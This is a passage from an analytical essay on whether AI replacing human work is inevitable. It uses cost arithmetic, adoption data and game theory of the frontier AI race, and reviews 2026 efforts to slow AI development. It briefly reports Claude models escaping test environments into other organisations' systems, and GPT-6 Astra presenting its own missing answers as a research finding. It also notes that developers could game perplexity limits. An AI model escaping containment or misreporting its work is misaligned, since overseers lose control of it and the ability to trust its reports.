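Steps 1 to 4 are about creation, step 5 is about adoption by some companies and then by their competitors, and steps 6 and 7 are about adoption everywhere. Step 5 follows only if replacements are the better choice after counting all their costs, and a machine's ability to do the work in principle doesn't establish that. Step 6 is about AI in general, but a nation could use AI tools in every industry and still forbid companies to replace its teachers or judges. The essay gives no separate reason to think that such a nation would fall far behind.

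The example for step 2 is cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum can clean more rooms but still has to be in each one, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. This is an advantage where cleaners are scarce, but it doesn't make each room cheaper to clean. If a cleaner and a vacuum together cost 160 a day and clean 16 rooms, each room costs 10. If a robot costs 200 a day and cleans 10 rooms, each room costs 20, however many robots there are. Mass production might lower the robot's price, but the argument would then depend on that price rather than on the absence of a person.

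Tools can also do most of a job without doing all of it. If AI does nine-tenths of the work and a person does the rest, labour costs per unit fall by 90%, leaving aside the cost of the AI. Removing the person saves at most another 10% of the original labour cost. In a competitive market, that saving can be enough to make companies automate fully, just as railways took the grain trade by saving merchants 2 cents a bushel. But a government that required companies to keep the person would give up only that last 10%. It would give up more where speed matters and the person is the slowest part of the process.

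### Could anything refute the claim?

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions come soon after they become possible, citing the telephone and other simultaneous inventions, and they add GPT-4 as a recent case. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Drago replies that AI arrived early because of choices people made. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind most language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Both accounts could be partly right, since cheap computing makes a model possible but somebody still has to pay for it. If Drago is even half right, though, the date depended on decisions that could have gone differently.

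His main objection is that nothing could refute the claim. The essay begins with technologies in general and later narrows to those that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage. Whenever someone names a technology that people have gone without, a defender can answer that its advantage wasn't decisive. The claim is empty if the only evidence that the advantage wasn't decisive is that people went without the technology.

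The best answer to Drago's charge is to measure a technology's advantage before anyone knows who will adopt it. This is possible for AI, because one can compare what an AI and a worker cost for work of the same quality. Suppose that by 2030 AI can keep any firm's accounts as accurately as an accountant for a tenth of the price, but in 2040 most firms still employ accountants although no law requires it. That would be strong evidence against steps 5 and 7. Drago's charge is therefore a stronger objection to the essay's history, where Barnett and his co-founders judge cloning and nuclear power in hindsight, than to its forecast.

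The forecast still needs a date, which the essay doesn't give. Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below what people need to survive within the next 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. These odds are about wages, not automation, so they don't contradict the forecast, but they leave much more room for other futures than the statement that the future is already written.

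### Could people change which option wins?

Drago also argues that people can change which technology is competitive. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power before either could compete, and costs fell as production grew. In a hypothetical case, a new technology costs 400 a unit, the old one costs 100, and each doubling of total production cuts the new one's cost by 20%. The new technology would cost about 105 after six doublings and about 84 after seven. Without a subsidy, hardly anyone would buy the early units, so the cost would stay near 400 and the old technology would seem impossible to replace.

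Drago wants people to do the same for AI that helps workers. He suggests models that learn from one person's knowledge and act only for that person, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He expects these tools to improve quickly because individuals who want to stay employed far outnumber companies that want to automate, and more customers provide faster feedback. He also thinks the opportunity may not last, since people who have lost their incomes can't buy tools.

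Barnett and colleagues could answer that solar panels spread once they became cheap, as their theory predicts, and that panels do the same job as a coal plant. The subsidies changed how people got electricity but didn't lead anyone to do without it.

The comparison also leaves out wages. Suppose a worker with an AI tool costs 60 per unit of output, of which 40 is the wage, while an agent that replaces the worker costs 80. If the agent's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, it reaches 51 after two doublings and 33 after four. The agent then costs less than the wage alone, so even with a free tool the worker can't compete without accepting less pay or adding something that buyers value. Subsidies for helpful tools could therefore delay replacement, perhaps for a long time. Keeping people in their jobs permanently would require either a contribution the agent can't make or a law.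 Drago admits he can't guarantee that his approach will work, and adds that Mechanize can't guarantee the opposite.

A different objection is that history sometimes depends on one person. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. If small events can matter so much and their effects multiply over time, the course of technology should become harder to predict the further ahead we look.

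The lasting effect of small events depends on whether anything corrects them. Suppose chance moves a country's technology forward or back by a typical amount of 1 each year. If these movements simply add up, the country will typically be about 10 away from its expected path after a hundred years, because the typical total of random movements grows with the square root of their number. If competition closes half of any gap each year, the typical distance never exceeds about 1.2. The inevitability argument requires this kind of correction, which is plausible for companies in the same market but much less so for a nuclear war, which no competitor could have put right. Petrov's decision is good evidence that individual choices can affect the future of technology, but it has little bearing on whether companies would keep refusing a cheaper way to do their work.

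*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a broadly determinist point of view, disputes step 6 instead. Its counterexample is the Amish, who still live without much modern technology, although in a feudal age a stronger neighbour might have conquered them. The example is fair for communities, but the Amish live inside a powerful state that uses modern technology, so they don't show that a state could refuse it as safely. The reply also predicts that the Teamsters, an American union, will fight self-driving cars and that the American Medical Association will fight to keep work for doctors. In its forecast, these fights cause delays and, in the case of the cars, deaths.

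### When a worse but cheaper model wins

Step 3 depends on cost as much as ability, and a comparison from December 2026 shows how two AI models differed on both. Amazon had just released Ergo, a model that anyone can download and run. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the model's training. Ergo passed 65% at an average cost of $1.41 a task, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, passed 85%. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

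Let an attempt cost 1 with Ergo and 10 with Opus, and let F be the cost of a failure in the same units. The average cost of a task is then

Ergo: 1 + 0.35F

Opus: 10 + 0.15F

These are equal when 0.20F = 9, so Opus is the better choice only if a failure costs more than 45 (about $63). If an engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, 38 minutes of repairs would cost that much, and many software faults take longer to fix.

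A company can also try Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus, for an average cost of 1 + 0.35 × 10 = 4.5. The failure rate is then at most 15%, the same as with Opus alone, at less than half the price. But somebody has to notice which of Ergo's answers are wrong, and the saving disappears if checking each one costs more than 5.5, or about $8, which pays for less than five minutes of the engineer's time. The Rundown AI sensibly advises buyers to compare the cost of an acceptable result, including retries and human review.

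The break-even point varies widely by task. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon reports 74% for Ergo and 71% for Opus, so the cheaper model is also slightly better. On Amazon's own very long tasks, Ergo scores 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If Opus also costs ten times as much there, it is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than about 23 times the price of one Ergo attempt.

Ordinary users may not see a tenfold gap in cost. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave Ergo and Opus the same podcast transcript to turn into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Opus returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20 and asked before including a personal topic, which Bien thought was worth the extra money. One job proves little, but buyers may care about things a pass rate doesn't measure. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent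 Model Releases on GDPx* that paying for Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, already isn't justified for many tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to people. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger pointed out that AI doesn't have to do a job better if it can do it much more cheaply. He thought companies might replace competent people with less competent AI on a large scale, and that this would be bad. The table below adds an imaginary person who charges $150 a task and fails 5% of the time. It gives the average total cost of a task, in dollars, for different costs of failure.

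| Cost of one failure | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 17 | 151 |
| 100 | 36 | 29 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 351 | 164 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 1,751 | 764 | 400 |

The person is the most reliable option in every row but the cheapest only in the last. When a failure costs $1,000, Opus replaces the person even though it fails three times as often.

Krueger's worry is most serious when someone else pays for the failures. If a failure does $5,000 of harm but the company bears only $500 of it, the company's own cost is $89 with Opus and $175 with the person. It will choose Opus, even though the total cost to everyone is $764 with Opus and $400 with the person. A law that made companies pay for the whole harm would reverse the choice without banning anything. So even where companies have to choose the cheaper option to compete, governments have some influence over which option is cheaper.

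### What it costs to fit AI to a firm

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of preparing a model for a particular firm's work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes research on this cost for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Its example is a bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so a camera system that did all the checking would save at most $14,400 a year, far less than such a system costs.

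A large bakery can spread the same cost over more workers. If the system costs $100,000 a year and saves $2,880 per baker, it starts to pay at 35 bakers. The farmer's threshold for buying a tractor works the same way, but is measured in acres instead of bakers. Ten small bakeries with 50 bakers between them could also pass the threshold by sharing one system for $10,000 each, if it works in all ten without much adjustment.

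The research covered 414 visual tasks. Machines could technically do about 80% of this work, but at the prices of the time it made financial sense to replace only 23% of it, measured by workers' pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88%.

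These figures use wages from 2022 and systems that engineers had to train for each job, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they describe current AI. Newer models can follow written instructions and need less special training. A firm still has to give the model access to its records, find out where it fails and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. This work depends on how the firm operates, and a better model won't remove all of it.

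Brookings also reports that the cost of AI systems has to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise steadily, which helps explain how adoption can be slow while progress is rapid. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But suppose each tenfold fall in total cost makes another 15% of tasks worth automating. If that cost halves every year, a tenfold fall takes 3.3 years, and going from 20% of tasks to 80% takes about 13 years. The rise will take longer if the model gets cheaper but the staff and data needed to install it do not.

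### How much work AI does now

In US Census Bureau data for 2018, fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies, but these tended to be large and accounted for 18% of employment, according to a study by McElheran and colleagues that Brookings cites. Neither percentage measures how much work AI was doing, because both count a firm that was trying AI in one office the same way as a firm that had automated a department.

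Surveys of individuals show much wider use since then. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) covered 9,000 people in eight countries. Nearly half used AI at least weekly, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier, and a quarter used it every day. People can use a chatbot that often without any employer replacing anyone, so these figures are evidence that AI tools are spreading but provide very little evidence about step 7.

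The Remote Labor Index provides more direct evidence by testing AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a new record of 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5. The rise took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

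AI still fails on five projects out of six, but its success rate has risen sixfold in less than a year. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose by a factor of about seven. If they rose by as much again in the next eight months, the success rate would reach about 58%, and another eight months would take it to 91%. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the remaining projects may be harder. Still, today's low success rate is weak evidence that replacement is far off, because the rate is likely to keep rising.

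In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's standards for its staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

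Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

A score of 65% is further from full replacement than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that rises to 60%, and at 99% to about 90%. An employer may therefore need someone to correct nearly all of a model's work through years of improvement, then find within a short time that most of it needs no correction. Epoch has already reached that point with one task, a simple charting exercise. It removed the exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and it now partly automates that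 step in its daily work.

Music is an unusual case because AI already does the whole job, yet listeners mostly choose other music. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, generated by people trying to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of all streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, real listeners playing AI tracks account for 0.3% of all streams.

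Poor quality doesn't easily explain this, because in a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people couldn't tell which was which. Part of the explanation is that Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Another part may be that a new song competes with every song already recorded, so making more songs cheaply doesn't create more listening.

Many listeners also want to know that a person made the music. In the November survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated songs. But people can't act on this preference unless they know which songs are AI-generated. Wendel reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one such track.

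This bears on step 1, because if part of what a customer wants is a human musician, a machine can't do that part of the job, however good its songs are. The same might be true of some nurses, priests and athletes, but probably not of accountants. Where nobody labels work as made by a human or a machine, customers may not be able to insist on a human.

### A different outcome or a later date?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known case against rapid replacement in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. They argue that after a better method is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, and people and institutions have to change how they work, as factory owners did before electric motors raised productivity. They expect these changes to be slowest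 where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Krueger expects much faster change. In the same testimony on openparliament.ca, he said that AI would be an extremely competitive replacement for most human labour within a few years, and that this belief justifies the huge investments in AI. Barnett and his co-founders expect the same result but don't say when.

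These writers agree that AI will spread through the economy, but disagree about when it will happen and how it will affect jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI systems. According to step 2 of the Mechanize argument, the person doing the checking is a bottleneck that competition will remove.

Whether Narayanan and Kapoor's human supervisors will give way to the full automation that Barnett and his co-founders predict probably depends on the work. Suppose a human check costs 30 per task and catches 80% of failures, and each failure costs 1,000. If the AI fails on 15% of tasks, the check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 120 per task. Once the failure rate drops below 3.75%, the check costs more than it saves. If a failure costs 100,000 instead, the check is worth keeping until the failure rate drops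 below about 0.04%. In low-stakes work, supervisors may therefore be a stage on the way to full automation. In surgery or air traffic control, they could last a very long time, particularly if the law requires them or if AI is bad at checking its own work.

One way to test the two forecasts is to watch what employers do after AI meets their standards. If most hand the work over within a year or two, as Epoch began to do with its charts, then the main obstacle was AI's ability, and that obstacle will shrink as models improve. If they keep the same people at the same tasks for ten or twenty years, the obstacle is organisational or legal, as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. Epoch is a small group that studies AI, so it probably hands work to AI faster than a hospital or tax office would.

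Even a disagreement only about when automation will come can matter a great deal to the people affected. A 35-year-old accountant whose profession disappears in five years needs another job. If it takes forty years, she can work until she retires, younger people can train for something else, and successive governments will have a chance to decide which jobs people should still do.

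## Frontier AI and whether rivals can hold back together

Very few people control how quickly AI improves, because only a handful of companies, in the United States and China, can build *frontier* models, the most capable ones of their time. Much stronger AI is unavoidable in the next few years only if it is unavoidable for these companies and for the two governments that could stop them.

In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said the industry should slow down, but none gave up building stronger models. Some may have been insincere, but people who want to slow down can still end up racing if each expects the others to.

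### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, which could be companies or states, each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 6, because they still benefit from weaker AI. If either races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that lowers each one's payoff by 30.

A developer that races against a restrained rival wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p. This is more than 6 only if p is below 10%. Below that threshold, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two shops with electric signs.

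Above 10%, each developer would rather hold back as long as the other does. But if the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and a developer that joins in at least has an even chance of winning. If p is 20%, a developer can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −6 |
| Race | 2 | −2 |

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Neither developer is tempted to cheat a rival that it trusts, but each will race if it doesn't trust the other. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 6q − 30p(1 − q), and racing is worth (10 − 40p)q + (5 − 35p)(1 − q). Holding back is the better choice when q is greater than 5(1 − p)/(1 + 35p), which gives these values:

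| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 2% |

The 10% threshold depends on invented payoffs. If winning were worth 20, the threshold would be 28%. If a catastrophe had a payoff of −300, it would be about 1.3%.

Losing could also be worth much less than 0. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If losing is worth −10, the threshold stays at 10%, but the confidence needed when p is 20% rises from 50% to 67%.

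The two developers may also disagree about p. Suppose one thinks it is 5% and the other thinks it is 30%. The optimist will race whatever the other does. The pessimist expects this and will race too, because it estimates that racing is worth −5.5 and holding back alone is worth −9. One optimist is enough to start a race that the other side considers disastrous, so evidence that changes the optimist's mind could do more good than a promise.

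Developers have had some evidence of this kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. These were far from catastrophes, and people can reasonably disagree about how much they should raise estimates of p.

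Verification helps on both sides of the threshold. Above it, developers who can see that a rival is keeping an agreement can be confident enough to keep it too. Below it, verification can make cheating worse than keeping the agreement. If p is 5%, a developer that races in secret can expect 8, against 6 for keeping the agreement. But if the rival finds out in time to race on equal terms, the developer can expect only 3.25. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of being discovered that early is below about 42%.

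However, cheating has to be discovered early. Many people in the industry worry about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. If this gave a cheat a decisive lead within weeks, an extreme case of the quick payoff condition, inspections twice a year would come too late.

Trust is harder with more rivals. If a company has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%.

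A developer can sometimes do better by holding back alone, because a rival with nobody close behind may take more care. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% when two developers race but only 10% when one goes ahead by itself. The second developer then does better by holding back, which is worth −3 to it, than by racing, which is worth −5.5. This result depends on the leader using its extra time for safety, which the second developer can't guarantee.

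So the competitive pressure in Dafoe's theory doesn't by itself make this race unavoidable. A change of leaders would make no difference if everyone who might plausibly run these companies and governments put the danger below the threshold, and nobody could verify an agreement. But people in similar positions disagree widely about the danger, so it matters who is in charge and what they believe. It also matters whether they think the other side will inevitably race, since that belief gives them a reason to race too.

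### Borretti's argument from concentration

Borretti thinks frontier AI is unusually easy to restrain because so few organisations can build it. Borretti counts in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. So few people have the necessary skills that the same ones keep moving between companies. Among states, only the United States and China are in the race.

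If a lone genius could find the right algorithm and run a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, on a laptop, no law could reliably prevent it. But a government that wanted to stop today's frontier companies would at least know where to find them. Borretti adds that when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland were all interested in nuclear weapons, their spread would have looked more inevitable than frontier AI does now.

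Two is probably an undercount, since Google also builds frontier models and some Chinese developers are not far behind. But even ten companies would be very few compared with the millions of farmers who could have bought a tractor. When staff move between companies, secret projects become harder to hide, but the best methods also spread to competitors.

Having few developers makes restraint feasible, but they also need a reason to want it. For Borretti, that reason is the danger of superintelligence. Borretti argues that people would lose control of it and so wouldn't receive the benefits that others say make it too valuable to refuse. Borretti answers the claim that China will build it anyway by saying that China's leaders can understand the danger as well as anyone else and don't want to destroy themselves.

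In the game, both replies amount to the claim that p is very high. If p is 90%, a developer should hold back even if its rival has only a 2% chance of doing the same, so Borretti is right that cooperation would be easy among people who all believed p was that high. The replies won't persuade someone who thinks p is 5%. Borretti and those who want to beat China therefore disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about whether Chinese leaders keep their promises.

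Borretti's further claim that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation is doubtful. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that American legislation has largely stalled, though President Trump's dislike of new rules may explain this better than the companies' influence does.

### How quickly frontier abilities spread

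Even if only a few companies can reach a new level of ability first, many more may be able to reach it later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computation needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 5 × 10²³, in three years.

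The difference matters to an inspector because it affects how easy the chips are to find. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would need about 29,000 chips to do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That many chips take up a large data centre and use a great deal of electricity. Doing 5 × 10²³ operations in the same time would take fewer than 150 chips, which could fit in an ordinary building.

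Frontier models may already need less computation than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

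These figures worried one user of the forum LessWrong, because many plans for an international agreement depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Plan A, for example, would even let developers publish their algorithms, because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) warns that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to use them too, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

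Nesov's point reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering any limit on computation, and each reduction would give inspectors more organisations to monitor.

Efficiency might improve more slowly under an agreement. The sixfold estimate comes from a period when the leading companies were doing research as fast as they could. If they slowed down and shared less, their followers would have fewer ideas to copy. If efficiency only tripled each year, bringing 10²⁶ operations down to 10²⁵ would take about 25 months instead of 15.

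These figures also weaken Borretti's argument about vast sums. If the final training run for a strong model needs only a moderately large data centre, much of the money must go to other things, such as experiments and serving customers. A follower who already knows which methods work can skip many of the experiments, so the high cost is a much weaker barrier to followers than to the first developer to reach a new level of ability.

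Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread abilities even faster, because nobody can recall a model after its release. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, the model led all other open-weight models on an index of AI progress, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. If American companies stopped for a year and everyone else continued at the same pace, open-weight models would catch up within that year.

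Followers might slow down too, if part of their speed comes from copying the leaders. But once they had caught up, they would face the same choice about going further, and most of the strongest followers are Chinese. An agreement among American companies alone can therefore hold back the frontier for roughly as long as their lead lasts, and holding it back for longer would require an agreement that includes China.

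### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

The main proposals and agreements of 2026 differ greatly in what they would restrict.

| Attempt | What it restricts | Whom it binds now | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing, since it is a request for tools to slow AI | Nobody | No check, because there is nothing to enforce |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Anthropic, by its own choice | Anthropic's own word, perhaps with help from the evaluators inside the company |
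| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and risky training | Nobody | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies |
| OpenAI's common limits | How far ability may grow before safeguards improve | Nobody | Perplexity and other measurements |
| White House accord | Weak safety controls, but not ability or speed | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors that the companies hire |
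| Bills in Congress | Dangerous models and, in one draft, the speed of progress | Nobody | A federal regulator |
| American and Chinese talks | Nothing specific | Neither government | A channel for reporting incidents, without inspections |

In a letter on 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the American government for a way to slow AI development if necessary (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted it to support an international effort, because a company that slowed down alone might fall behind. In terms of the game, they were asking for a way to assure each company that the others would slow down too. The signatures are also evidence that many people who do the work would accept a slower pace, although signing was much easier for them than slowing down would be.

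#### Amodei's proposals

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

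At the end of November Amodei outlined a law that would put some of this into practice. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept evaluators inside their offices. They would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, which could grow (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

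The detailed plan was less popular than the general call. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coldly outside Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

Sacks's criticism fits some parts of the plan better than others. A large company can afford audits that might ruin a small one, so a law requiring them of every company would protect the leaders. But a compulsory wait after each frontier model would slow the leaders most, since followers rarely build one. Whether the law would favour Anthropic therefore depends largely on which companies would have to pay for the tests and audits.

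The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei is asking for too little. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, Amodei proposed slowing to about 50 km/h, while Häggström thought the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

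Häggström assumes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. If each generation otherwise took 60 days, those waits would make the process 23% longer, while 75-day waits would more than double its length. The actual slowdown may be smaller in both cases, because researchers could use the previous model while they waited. Anthropic calls its wait a small first step and an experiment. It is more useful for testing whether a company can follow such a rule than for slowing the race.

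#### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has proposed limits on models' ability instead of waiting periods. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to adopt common limits and to cross each one only once they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as one way to measure ability. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words.

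OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models to start the process. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below OpenAI's latest figure would have taken about 27 months to reach at the old rate, but would take about four at the new one. An agreement that takes a year to negotiate may therefore set a limit that developers have already passed.

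Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. This is a small example of how rivals can build assurance by taking turns revealing information that could help their competitors. But OpenAI measured its models on text from its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. An agreement would need a shared test, which developers would have to keep out of their training data.

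Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model useful. It depends on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan points out that a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to put more effort into this later stage.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast over time as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, completely halting progress in perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress, so two years of progress would take almost four. Ivanov isn't sure that it does hold, because companies might improve the later stage of training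 faster if it were the only one they could improve.

Developers could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing or relying on each company's own argument that its model is safe, because perplexity is at least a number.

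#### The White House accord

The companies made their most formal commitment at the White House on 29 September, when Elon Musk, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to send the reports to a committee of its board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino explains. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

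The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It will be easy to see whether the companies take these first steps on time, but harder to tell whether the audits are any good, since each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

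A company could keep every promise in the accord and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But auditors who already understand a company's systems could later check whether it was keeping to a limit on development speed. The accord also commits the companies to regular meetings about safety standards, where they could discuss such a limit.

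#### Congress and the states

A law could bind companies that would rather not take part. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but the company could still use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating the race. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At Ho and colleagues'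 rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about 15-fold in that time.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass an AI bill, but it would normally need Trump's signature. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier AI (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). These laws could help outsiders judge how dangerous the models are, which matters if developers are racing because they underestimate the danger.

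#### The United States and China

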